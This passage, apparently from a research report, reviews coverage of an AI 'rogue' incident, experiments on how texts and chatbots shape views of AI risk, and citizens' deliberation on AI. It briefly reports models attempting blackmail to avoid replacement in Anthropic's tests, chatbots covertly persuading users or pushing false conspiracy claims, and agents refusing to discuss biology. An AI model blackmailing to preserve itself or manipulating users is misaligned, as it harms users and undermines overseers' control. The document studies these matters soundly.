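The two complaints are partly about different things. Most of the "rogue" headlines that critics cite date from July, when the story was new and few facts were known. Mowshowitz was writing about late August, when there was much more to report but the story was no longer as new. He was also complaining about the story's prominence, while the critics were complaining about its tone. Both complaints could be right, since the press could have run too many alarming headlines in the first week and too few careful articles in the sixth. Patel's essay, which had more than 3,000 likes on its own page by early September, may have been so influential partly because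 few large outlets had told the whole story in plain language.

To measure the coverage usefully, researchers would need to find every item on the incident that a fixed list of newspapers, broadcasters and websites published from 16 July to the end of September. They would record how prominently each item appeared, whether the headline used "rogue" or a similar word, and whether the text mentioned the lowered safeguards and the delay in noticing. To judge whether there was too much or too little coverage, they would also need a comparison, such as the coverage of a large criminal hack in the same year.

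## What changes people's minds about AI risk

Experiments so far suggest that a text's claims about AI affect readers' beliefs more than whether its wording is human-like. Critics of the word "rogue" assume that describing software as if it were a person changes those beliefs. The experiments give randomly chosen groups different texts and compare their answers. Most measure only how far opinions move, though, and people can change their minds about a risk without understanding it any better.

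### Human-like wording and explicit warnings

For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou and three colleagues recruited Americans with no computer science background between January and May 2026. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading one of five packets, each containing seven or eight pages of extracts from three articles. Four packets were neutral explainers, two about language models and two about the recommendation systems behind services such as YouTube. For each technology, one packet used anthropomorphic language, such as a reference to how models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other gave the same facts in more mechanical terms. The fifth packet warned of catastrophe and included extracts from Anthropic's article on the blackmail tests. After removing people who failed a reading test, the researchers had 815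 responses, 97 of them from people who read the warnings.

They analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how probable the results would be if a text had an effect with how probable they would be if it had none. If the results are five times as probable with an effect, someone who first thought the two possibilities equally likely should now put the chance of an effect at 5/(5 + 1), or about 83%. By convention, a factor between 1/3 and 3 is inconclusive, one above 10 is strong evidence of an effect, and one below 1/10 is strong evidence of no effect.

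When Hou and colleagues pooled the two technologies, the evidence favoured human-like wording having no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. The pooled results on loss of control were 7.14 times more probable if the wording had no effect than if it had an effect. For the language-model texts alone, that ratio was only 1.94, so the experiment leaves open whether human-like descriptions of chatbots make people more afraid of losing control.

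The experiment also tested the claim that such language shifts blame from companies to machines. Participants read about harms involving AI and ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility. The pooled evidence favoured no effect of wording on any of the three rankings. But the harms were incidents such as a restaurant's chatbot giving wrong information about allergies, and the reading packets did not describe them. A headline about an agent that "went rogue" describes the harm itself, so it might affect blame more.

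The warnings had a clearer effect. The table shows how average scores on five-point scales changed after reading.

| Reading packet | Agreement with statements about losing control | Confidence in safety testing | View of AI's effect on society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | −0.29 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Language models, plain wording | −0.41 | +0.27 | +0.13 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | −0.75 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
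| Recommendation systems, plain wording | −0.69 | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Warnings | −0.14 | −0.32 | −0.40 |

The Bayes factor was 36.87 for the fall in confidence in safety testing and 147,324 for the more negative view of AI's effect on society. The second figure indicates very strong evidence that views changed, but they changed by less than half a point.

The result for the warnings on loss of control was inconclusive (a factor of 0.68) and is hard to interpret because the researchers asked different questions before and after people read the texts. The first set included the statement that AI can influence people's opinions, which is easy to agree with. The second included the much stronger statement that people may be unable to turn off advanced AI, which probably explains why agreement fell in all five groups. It fell least among readers of the warnings, so the warnings may have made people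 more worried than a neutral text would have, but the researchers did not test that comparison. The questions about safety testing also changed, but scores on them rose in the four neutral groups and fell only among readers of the warnings, so the new questions are unlikely to explain that fall.

*Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle, 2026) reports a German experiment in which 1,150 people read a short newspaper article, either positive or negative, about robots that work alongside people in factories. The framing changed how risky, beneficial and valuable readers judged such robots to be, and how they combined those judgements. After a negative article, the more risk people saw, the less weight they gave to the benefits, whereas after a positive one they weighed the two separately. The articles differed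 in their claims as well as their tone, since one positive version reported that robots reduce accidents, so the experiment is not evidence that tone alone changes minds.

Both experiments measured opinions soon after a single reading. Someone who sees hundreds of stories about scheming machines over several years might respond differently, and Hou and colleagues say their results do not rule this out.

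### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

In 2023, *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its claim that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk are not constructive. Critics who make this argument worry that discussing extinction takes time away from problems such as biased software and sexual deepfakes.

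Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about AI's existential risks makes the public less concerned about its immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

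Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who saw them rated AI as slightly more capable of causing those harms. Every group in the third experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

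In the second experiment, however, readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, enough for chance alone to produce three or four "significant" results at the 5% level. The finding was probably a fluke, since the larger third experiment did not replicate it.

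These experiments are good evidence against the idea that a few frightening headlines make people forget about biased software. They are weaker evidence about politics, because people can rate two dangers as serious at the same time, but a parliamentary committee with time for ten hearings has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, also notes that the findings leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, which promotes fairness and accountability in AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money for rival AI camps had polarised the field and undermined policy when civil rights needed more attention. If she is right, surveys of readers could not detect this form of distraction.

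Critics would still have to show that talk of extinction caused the neglect of AI's present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that such talk distracts people by attracting hype and investment to AI. It suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people more worried about existential risk. A better test would be to track legislative hearings, research grants and regulators' staffing over several years and check whether work on present harms shrank as attention to catastrophe grew.

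### A talk at Harvard

A headline takes seconds to read, so its effect may not show how much a full argument can change people's minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spent about 13 minutes arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, as he does in his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions afterwards.

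About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, assuming that companies went largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from one range (40–60%) to the next (60–80%). The mean rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people chose the same range both times.

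Estimates changed most among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject. Nine of them raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average rise of 12 points. The estimates of those who had heard a great deal changed by 3 points on average. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate and two lowered theirs, which is too few to show a pattern. The groups had started with similar estimates, so the event seems to have caused the difference between them.

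This audience was unusually worried about AI even before Soares spoke. Its median estimate was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers had given in a 2023 survey, and 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a 2023 national poll. People who choose to attend a talk on such a book are probably more open to its argument than most.

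The survey also had no comparison group that heard a different speaker. Newcomers might have moved just as far in the other direction after hearing someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated. Soares was testing the effect of his own talk, and some newcomers may have felt pressure to agree with him, though the survey was anonymous. Nobody contacted the newcomers again to see whether the change lasted.

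### Persuasion by AI systems

People may now hear arguments about AI from AI systems. Researchers have mostly studied AI persuasion on other political topics, so the results apply to opinions about AI risk only by analogy.

In experiments, chatbots are very persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared them with professional canvassers, championship debaters and other people in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive even when the human experts had chosen their own topics and done research, and stood to win £1,000. The systems' advantage seems to have come from giving more information more quickly. After coaching, experts could match an AI system that had to write at human speed and length. In a separate test, AI was nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising money for charity.

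In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a conversation with a chatbot was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model, and 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

Chatbots changed people's views much less when researchers let people use them as they normally would. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The researchers concluded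 that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone to have a political argument.

The open conversation probably worked better because it contained much more argument. Being open about trying to persuade people seems to make little difference by itself. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy theories, telling people that an AI system would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. The effect did weaken when the system was prevented from using facts and reasoned counterarguments.

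A Google DeepMind study of 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India found that a chatbot with a hidden goal could shift some beliefs and spending decisions. According to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending*, the model did so even when the researchers told it not to deceive anyone. This does not contradict the eight-week experiment, because DeepMind's participants had to exchange at least five messages with the model on a topic the researchers chose, which ordinary chatbot users rarely do.

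These findings suggest that a company that secretly slanted its chatbot's answers to make AI seem safer might move opinion by about a point in two months. That is far too little to overturn the large majorities who want outside safety standards, though it could decide a close vote. The experiment does not rule out larger effects over several years. It also does not rule out larger effects from a chatbot that strengthens views people already hold, since the one tested always argued against them.

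Open persuasion is more powerful but harder to spread. If 5% of voters had a conversation that moved them by 21 points, average opinion among all voters would shift by about 1 point. To shift it by 10 points, nearly half the electorate would have to take part, and some of the effect would fade. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI persuades people better than experts do in studies, but that there is no evidence it is changing minds outside them. However, a well-run covert campaign might leave little evidence.

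### Films, personal use and paid campaigns

People often attribute public fear of AI to films. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a survey in which 58% of respondents got information about AI from films, television and social media. In another survey, from 2016, only 19% had seen none of several films about AI, such as *The Terminator*. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought that popular stories polarise opinion about AI and distract people from what it can really do. One suggested that stories about superintelligence are easy to talk about because they are so vivid, but that this does not make what they describe the greatest risk.

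These surveys measure exposure and opinion, not the effect of watching a film. Four in five people have seen at least one such film, and those who haven't may differ from them in many other ways, such as age. Films also don't explain the timing of public concern well. *The Terminator* came out in 1984, but most of the recent rise in American concern came within months of ChatGPT's release. Films may have supplied the images people used to interpret a new product, but showing this would require experiments that randomly assign people to watch different films.

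Using AI might reassure people, or it might show them how often AI goes wrong. There is some experimental evidence that talking to a chatbot increases trust. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), people rated their trust in generative AI before and after discussing a conspiracy theory with a chatbot. On a seven-point scale, trust rose by 0.37 points when the chatbot argued against the theory and by 0.52 when it argued for the theory, often with false claims. A conversation can therefore make people trust a system that is misleading them. But trusting a chatbot's answers is different from believing that people can control its successors. In Pew's surveys, general concern about AI hardly changed between 2023 and 2026, while many more people began using chatbots. Wider use has not removed that concern, though concern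 might have risen more without it.

Safety groups that pay popular video makers reach far more people than they could alone. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that ControlAI's own YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while an episode it sponsored on the science channel SciShow drew 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley, California, required experienced video makers to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, from workplace automation to catastrophe.

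The groups do not fully control the message they pay for. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode, told the newspaper that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". Another creator, Drew Spartz, put "murder" in the title of his video about the blackmail tests. He has since moved towards stories about how AI might take over the world, because stories appeal to "the most primal caveman emotion". More people will probably watch such a video than a careful account of a safety evaluation, but they may learn less from it.

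A campaign could test whether a video changes minds by advertising it in 20 randomly chosen cities and then surveying people there and in 20 others. If concern rose equally in both groups of cities, the video probably caused little of the increase.

### Learning or just changing one's mind

A rise in concern after a talk could mean that people understood the danger better or that the speaker frightened them. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Even honest persuasion may not leave people better informed, because a speaker can give good reasons for one side and omit those for the other.

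Costello and colleagues showed that people can change their minds without becoming better informed. They asked 3,996 Americans to choose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and had a chatbot argue for or against it. Nine in ten of the theories were false. In the first of four experiments, arguments for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and arguments against it lowered belief by 12.1. The sizes of the two effects did not differ significantly.

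The people the chatbot had misled also gave it higher marks for telling them things they had not heard before (6.15 out of 10, against 5.14) and thought its arguments were better. Feeling that you have learned something is therefore poor evidence that you have. The same caution applies to the Harvard talk, where average confidence rose along with estimates of the risk. Kestin and Soares took the link between the two as a sign that people had updated their beliefs, but people can also become more confident in a false belief.

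When a second conversation corrected the chatbot's false claims, belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 19.2 points, to below its original level. In another experiment, the researchers told the chatbot to use only accurate arguments. This made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories but hardly changed how well it argued against them, which suggests that true claims have an advantage when the chatbot is told to be accurate.

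Understanding and behaviour can also change separately. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans, some of whom had a short conversation with an AI assistant about inflation. The conversation changed how people's inflation expectations affected their spending, but left their understanding of economic concepts largely unchanged. Attitudes to AI rules may work similarly. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that people who sought out information knew more about European AI rules, while support for regulation depended more on trust and perceived risk. Teaching people what a law contains might therefore have little effect on their support for it.

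A study of what people learn about AI risk would need questions with known answers as well as questions about opinion. Researchers could randomly give people one of three accounts of the blackmail tests, or none. One account would be complete, one would omit that the testers had closed off the model's other options, and one would omit that models from several companies had behaved the same way. Participants would answer factual questions before and after, such as whether the engineer was real, whether the model could have avoided replacement in some other way, and whether only one company's models attempted blackmail.

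If the frightening account raised concern by 10 points and the complete one by 4, the frightening account would look more effective in a study that measured only opinion. The factual questions might show that only readers of the complete account had learned anything. The researchers could then tell everyone about the later training against blackmail and its limits. People who understood the account they read should be able to explain why each new fact matters. The researchers could question them again several months later to see what they remembered.

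The average change in opinion can also hide learning. Suppose one reader starts with a concern of 80 out of 100, believing that a real engineer received threats, and drops to 60 after learning that the scenario was invented. Another starts at 20, thinking that only one strange chatbot misbehaved, and rises to 40 after learning that others did too. Both readers have corrected a mistake, but their average concern stays at 50.

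## What happened when citizens were asked to deliberate on AI

People who want citizens to deliberate on AI claim that lay people can judge a difficult technology after studying it, and that their conclusions change decisions. A 1976 review of genetic research by a board of residents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave both claims some support. Deliberations on AI have mostly dealt with narrower questions than loss of control or the pace of development, and nobody had to act on the results.

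### A residents' board on genetic research

Recombinant DNA research joins DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s, some biologists feared that altered microbes could escape from a laboratory and spread disease. Many backed a voluntary halt to the riskiest experiments in 1974, and in February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar, California, to agree on rules. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, explains that they discussed the conditions under which the research should proceed, not whether it should. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that drew largely on those discussions. The guidelines ranked laboratory precautions from P1, the least strict, to P4, and relied on weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

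Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, and some of its own biologists objected. Mayor Alfred Vellucci called public hearings. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* recalls his warning of a creation that "slips beyond control and turns around to destroy the creator". MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976) records the hearings, where he told Harvard's delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", apparently meaning abbreviations, because most people in the room were laypeople. The city council then voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous experiments, according to *Current Opinion*, an article by the left-wing scientists' group Science for the People. The council also asked for a review board.

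The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the board's members himself. In a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976), he explained that he had rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would have spent their time trying to win over the rest. He had also rejected a panel of scientists, because the dispute had begun among scientists and he thought it would be hard to find any who knew the subject and had not already made up their minds. He picked nine laymen, according to Cramer's *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel*, though other accounts give seven or eight members. They included a former mayor, a structural engineer and a nun from a local hospital. None did biological research, but some were doctors and one was a public health nurse, so the board knew more about disease than a random group of residents would have.

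Sullivan asked the board whether research at the P3 level might harm public health in the city. The board could hire consultants, request laboratory plans and call for reports from the universities' safety committees. According to Cambridge Day, it met twice a week for four months and ran itself like a jury. It heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. In January 1977 it unanimously told the council that the research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra conditions.

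A month later the council made those conditions law by nine votes to none. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required laboratories to write a safety manual, train their staff, and test whether altered organisms resisted common antibiotics. Laboratories also had to try to detect escaped organisms in their workers' intestines and put an outsider on their safety committees. The city banned the most hazardous class of experiments. It could fine a laboratory $200 a day or close it, and a new city committee would oversee the work.

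### How far the precedent goes

Scientists on both sides respected the board. Dalton, in *DNA, Eventually*, reports praise from George Wald, who opposed the research, and from Matthew Meselson, who supported it, although Meselson thought one of the conditions was stricter than necessary. The verdict has held up well, since according to Cambridge Day there is no known public health crisis linked to the research anywhere.

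This is weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems, because the board mostly agreed with the NIH. A panel that had deferred to the government's experts would have reached nearly the same answer. Supporters of the research also had the more polished presentation, according to Cambridge Day, as well as the better data, and it is hard to tell which persuaded the board. But the extra conditions were more than a formality. The Nobel laureate David Baltimore complained that the ordinance prohibited work the NIH allowed.

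The board may also have missed the danger of deliberate misuse. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who took part in the early research, told The Harvard Crimson that people ignored this danger and that almost all the discussion was about accidental release. A narrow question makes a lay panel's job manageable, but the panel may overlook whatever the question leaves out. The board said that the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering were beyond its task. It judged a technical risk and left much of the debate about values to others, which is almost the reverse of what Xiyue proposes for AI.

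The board clearly changed decisions, in large part because of the moratorium. The universities could not resume the restricted experiments until the council acted, so the council could not quietly shelve the report. Waiting also did Harvard little harm because its laboratory would not be ready until May or June 1977. It harmed MIT more, since MIT already had a P3 laboratory. An AI company that had to stop training a model for six months would probably resist much harder.

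Researchers could also go elsewhere. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist, did important gene cloning experiments at a British biological warfare laboratory because he feared delays in Cambridge. A city that regulated AI training would have the same problem, since a company can train its models in another state or country.

The rules nearly disappeared. A 1978 ordinance accidentally repealed them, and by 1979 the oversight committee had lost too many members to enforce them. Scheffler found that the biotechnology company Biogen then helped revive them. Biogen wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and noted in an internal document that in Cambridge "the battle […] has been fought" while neighbouring towns remained uncertain. It accepted inspections and fees but objected to renewing its whole permit every year. A competitor, the Genetics Institute, had tried to set up a laboratory in neighbouring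 Somerville, which had no such rules, but gave up after 200 residents came to a meeting about it. About 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in Cambridge. The universities would have attracted many of them anyway, but the rules evidently did not drive the industry out.

### An assembly on AI, step by step

Most citizens' assemblies choose their members by lottery, unlike the Cambridge board. The federal technical university in Lausanne, EPFL, held one on AI for French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025, with the University of Geneva. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how it worked:

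1. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 randomly chosen addresses. Of the people who received a letter, 734 answered a questionnaire about AI, and 177 of those were willing and able to attend for four days. The organisers drew 40 of them, adjusting each volunteer's odds so that the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and politics.
2. On the first day, the members agreed on rules for discussion, heard an introduction to AI from an EPFL professor, Marcel Salathé, and talked to two members of parliament.
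3. On the second day, they questioned experts, compared notes in small groups and voted on which issues mattered most. This left eight clusters of issues.
4. Two weeks later, they reduced the eight clusters to five issues. Five groups then took one issue each and wrote objectives for it.
5. On the last day, the groups drafted proposals. The whole assembly debated them, voted where it had to choose, and watched the final wording appear on a large screen.
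6. Finally, 39 members filled in an exit survey.

The lottery corrected some biases better than others. People with degrees made up 44% of questionnaire respondents, 49% of volunteers and 37.5% of the 40 assembly members. For people on the political right, the figures were 11%, 7% and 8%. But only one in 40 people who received a letter volunteered, and weighting cannot correct for traits the organisers did not measure. People willing to give up two weekends to discuss AI are probably more curious about it than those who ignored the letter.

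The members produced 20 proposals, some for society at large and some for politicians. The proposals included a federal office for AI, a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for human-made work, stronger copyright, and an independent body to audit AI's ethical compliance. These are detailed enough for a legislature to debate, which is some evidence that lay people can work productively on AI after a short briefing. It does not show that they judged the technology correctly, because most of the proposals concern what Swiss society should do about AI, a question with no accepted answer to check them against.

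In one proposal, the members called for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as a possible recipient. EPFL had organised the assembly, helped to pay for it and supplied its main lecturer, who covered Swiss AI projects in his talk. The members may have had good reasons for suggesting EPFL, and they rated its team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but people cannot easily notice bias in the only briefing they receive. The members also said they viewed AI more favourably by the end. With no comparison group and one main lecturer, that change could reflect better understanding, the lecturer's outlook or the members' enjoyment of the fortnight.

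In the questionnaire, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. Roughly 40% chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI when asked to pick up to two priorities for Swiss policy. The preamble to the assembly's report describes AI as a "good servant, bad master" and calls for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions by themselves, but none of the proposals specifies those limits or who should enforce them. The preamble also suggests that AI may be developing too fast for politics. It urges politicians to act sooner but does not call for developers to slow down.

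Nobody was required to respond to the assembly. The organisers call its results a "working basis" for further discussion and, in EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, describe the report as a compass for policymakers.

### What other exercises asked

AI companies and universities have consulted the public about AI in several other ways. The table shows the main exercises since 2023. The companies did not promise in advance to adopt the results, and the universities could not make a legislature respond.

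| Exercise | Who took part | The question | Loss of control or pace of development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Which principles should a chatbot follow? | One general principle about controlling AI |
| OpenAI's June 2023 pilot | Members of the US public | Which AI risks matter most? | Risks in general, not pace |
| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs grants, 2023 | Ten teams and their volunteers | How can a company collect views on model behaviour? | No |
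| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | Over 1,000 people in several countries | How should models answer sensitive requests? | No |
| Stanford's national poll, October 2025 | 202 people nationally and 52 in Colorado | How should the law treat software that makes decisions about people? | No |
| Swiss assembly, November 2025 | 40 residents | Members chose the issues | In the preamble only |

Several of these exercises involved little or no deliberation. In Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project, people submitted short statements on a website and voted on other people's. They did not hear from experts or talk to one another. The organisers turned the most widely supported statements into principles, about half of which overlapped with those Anthropic's staff had written. The test model they trained on the public's principles showed less social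 bias than one trained on the staff's, and was about as good at language and mathematics. The project showed that a company can train a model on principles from the public, but it didn't test whether people make better judgements after studying a subject.

OpenAI's pilot came closest to the decisions that affect controllability. *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* (Andresen, 2023), an article on OpenAI's own forum, describes plans to have the American public rank the risks of AI. The ranking was supposed to inform the tests that models undergo and the criteria for releasing them. OpenAI could not learn from a ranking how much of any risk people would accept. Divya Siddarth, whose organisation ran the pilot with OpenAI, said that you can't ask people which evaluations they would design. But a company could explain a shutdown test to people and then ask what failure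 rate should block a release.

The teams with Democratic Inputs grants received $100,000 each, and their methods ranged from video discussions to AI systems that summarise opinions. In early 2024 OpenAI announced a team to build on their work, and its collective alignment project followed in August 2025. OpenAI asked participants to judge possible answers to sensitive requests and compared their preferences with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The two broadly agreed, and OpenAI changed some of the rules that participants disagreed with. Participants therefore influenced the rules, but OpenAI decided which changes to accept, and the changes concerned what a model should say, not whether to build a more autonomous one.

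Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* used a stronger method, the deliberative poll. Organisers survey a sample of people, give them balanced briefing materials, let them talk in small groups and question experts, and survey them again. Stanford also surveyed a control group of 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado who did not take part in the discussions. For example, if support for a rule rose from 50% to 64% among participants and from 50% to 55% in the control group, the news or answering the first survey might explain 5 points of the rise, leaving 9 for the deliberation. However, the samples were small. With 52 participants in Colorado, a result of 50% has a margin of error of almost 14 points, so only large shifts there would stand out.

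The participants discussed proposals from a Colorado law on predictive software that helps decide, for example, who gets a job or a home. The poll left out generative AI, so it did not cover the AI agents that prompt fears of a loss of control. Government Technology reports that Colorado's legislature delayed the law from February to June 2026. The delay came before the poll, so the deliberation did not cause it.

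Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has also worked with companies. Its *AI Wearables* describes forums with Meta in which 300 Americans and 250 Indians discussed privacy and user controls for wearable devices. Its *People Shaping AI* project brought the public into an industry-wide discussion of AI agents. Agents are much more relevant to controllability than wearables, but a forum about products may still start from the assumption that companies will build them.

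Governments have made few firm promises either. After a three-month process, a panel of about 150 randomly chosen EU citizens gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on democracy, which covered AI among many other topics. The Commission said the recommendations would "inform" its work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*.

### Proposals for an assembly with more influence

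No assembly has yet been asked to decide how fast companies should develop frontier AI. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose a global assembly to do this, which would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and governments.

The argument is based on the stag hunt, a model from game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate, but any of them can catch a hare alone. Suppose two countries each gain 10 if both slow down. A country that races gains 6 whatever the other does, and a country that slows down alone gains nothing. If a country thinks the other will slow down with probability *p*, it expects 10*p* from slowing down and 6 from racing. Slowing down is the better choice when *p* is above 0.6, so the countries mainly need reasons to trust each other.

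If a country could gain 12 by racing while its rival slowed down, it would do better to race no matter what it expected the rival to do. Then trust would not be enough, and the countries would need penalties or some other way to change the payoffs. Landemore and Tang think the first version is closer to the truth because a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. A government confident of controlling its own systems may disagree.

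They also argue that evaluators who are engaged by the companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds cannot reassure a rival government. A global assembly could be more credible, but it would still depend on technical experts to find out whether a laboratory had slowed down. The Cambridge board could ask for laboratory plans because the city backed it, but there is no world government to back a global assembly.

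*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes using government purchasing to give citizens influence over AI. A hundred randomly selected Americans would receive three months of briefings and then serve two-year terms. They would choose three constitutions for AI models from those submitted by companies, researchers and petitioners. Companies could decline to adopt any of the three, but would then be ineligible for federal contracts that required one. The panel's choices would have more force than a recommendation, but companies would still set the pace of development, as they would under Abiri's plan for a public constitution.

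Others want to attach deliberation to existing institutions. A report by the British group Connected by Data, summarised by The Living Library, suggests that citizens could review the results of AI summits and scientific reports. Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports that 99 people from government, business, universities and the wider public met in Edinburgh for a day in spring 2026 and called for a permanent citizens' assembly on AI. A permanent assembly could return to a question as the technology changed, whereas the Swiss members met for only four days.

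### AI agents that deliberate for people

Assemblies are slow and expensive, and they leave out almost everyone. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke et al., 2026) suggests that AI agents could deliberate on people's behalf. An agent would interview a person about an issue and then argue for that person's views in a discussion with other people's agents. Another AI system, the "Policy Writer", would redraft the policy after each round. People could then contribute to far more decisions. Their agents might also handle technical subjects, or see confidential information that a company or government could not show the public.

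The researchers first ran 1,000 discussions in which agents representing simulated people considered rules for "swarms" of AI agents. The agents proposed some interesting ideas, such as whistleblower protections for agents that report other agents, but they agreed too easily, finishing every discussion at the earliest point the system allowed. The researchers therefore switched to a task with built-in conflict, in which agents had to divide a budget among four priorities.

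The study measured influence by comparing the budget a simulated person wanted with the one the group chose. The similarity score was 100 minus half the sum of the differences. For example, if a person wanted to divide the money 40/30/20/10 and the group chose 30/30/20/20, the differences would total 20 points and the similarity would be 90.

In 5,947 of these discussions, people got more of what they wanted if they told their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rather than any of the other four models. Telling an agent to rely more on logic made no significant difference. A citizen who knew which instructions worked, or used a better model, could therefore gain influence without having a better argument. Agents also cannot represent people on dangerous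 subjects they refuse to discuss. The researchers had to discard 53 discussions because models refused to talk about biological research.

The third test involved 746 Americans, who each tried three ways of setting a budget for AI safety. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they joined a discussion with four AI agents, 6.9 when they sent an agent to represent them, and 6.1 when they gave their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy alone. Anthis and colleagues report that the representatives closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single system and direct participation. That figure comes from a separate questionnaire, and in the direct comparison above, the representatives closed only a little over half of the gap.

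People did not deliberate with one another in any of the three methods, since even in the direct discussion the other participants were AI agents. Participants split evenly on whether they would prefer an agent or a discussion with other humans, but they had tried only the agent. Their satisfaction is also weak evidence that the budgets were good. About 80% were moderately or extremely worried that someone could manipulate such a system, and one participant felt that their agent had been "steamrolled".

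The main objection to this approach comes from an earlier paper, *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026), which argues that an assembly is valuable for what it does to its members as well as for its recommendations. People learn to question their own views, weigh evidence and live with disagreement, and they lose these abilities if they don't use them. Agents that exchange arguments in their place would spare them the effort but also take away the practice. Chwalisz and colleagues would rather use AI to translate between members or sort their questions for experts. They present the claim that decisions are better when members exercise these skills partly as a hypothesis, and the experiment with 746 people did not test it.

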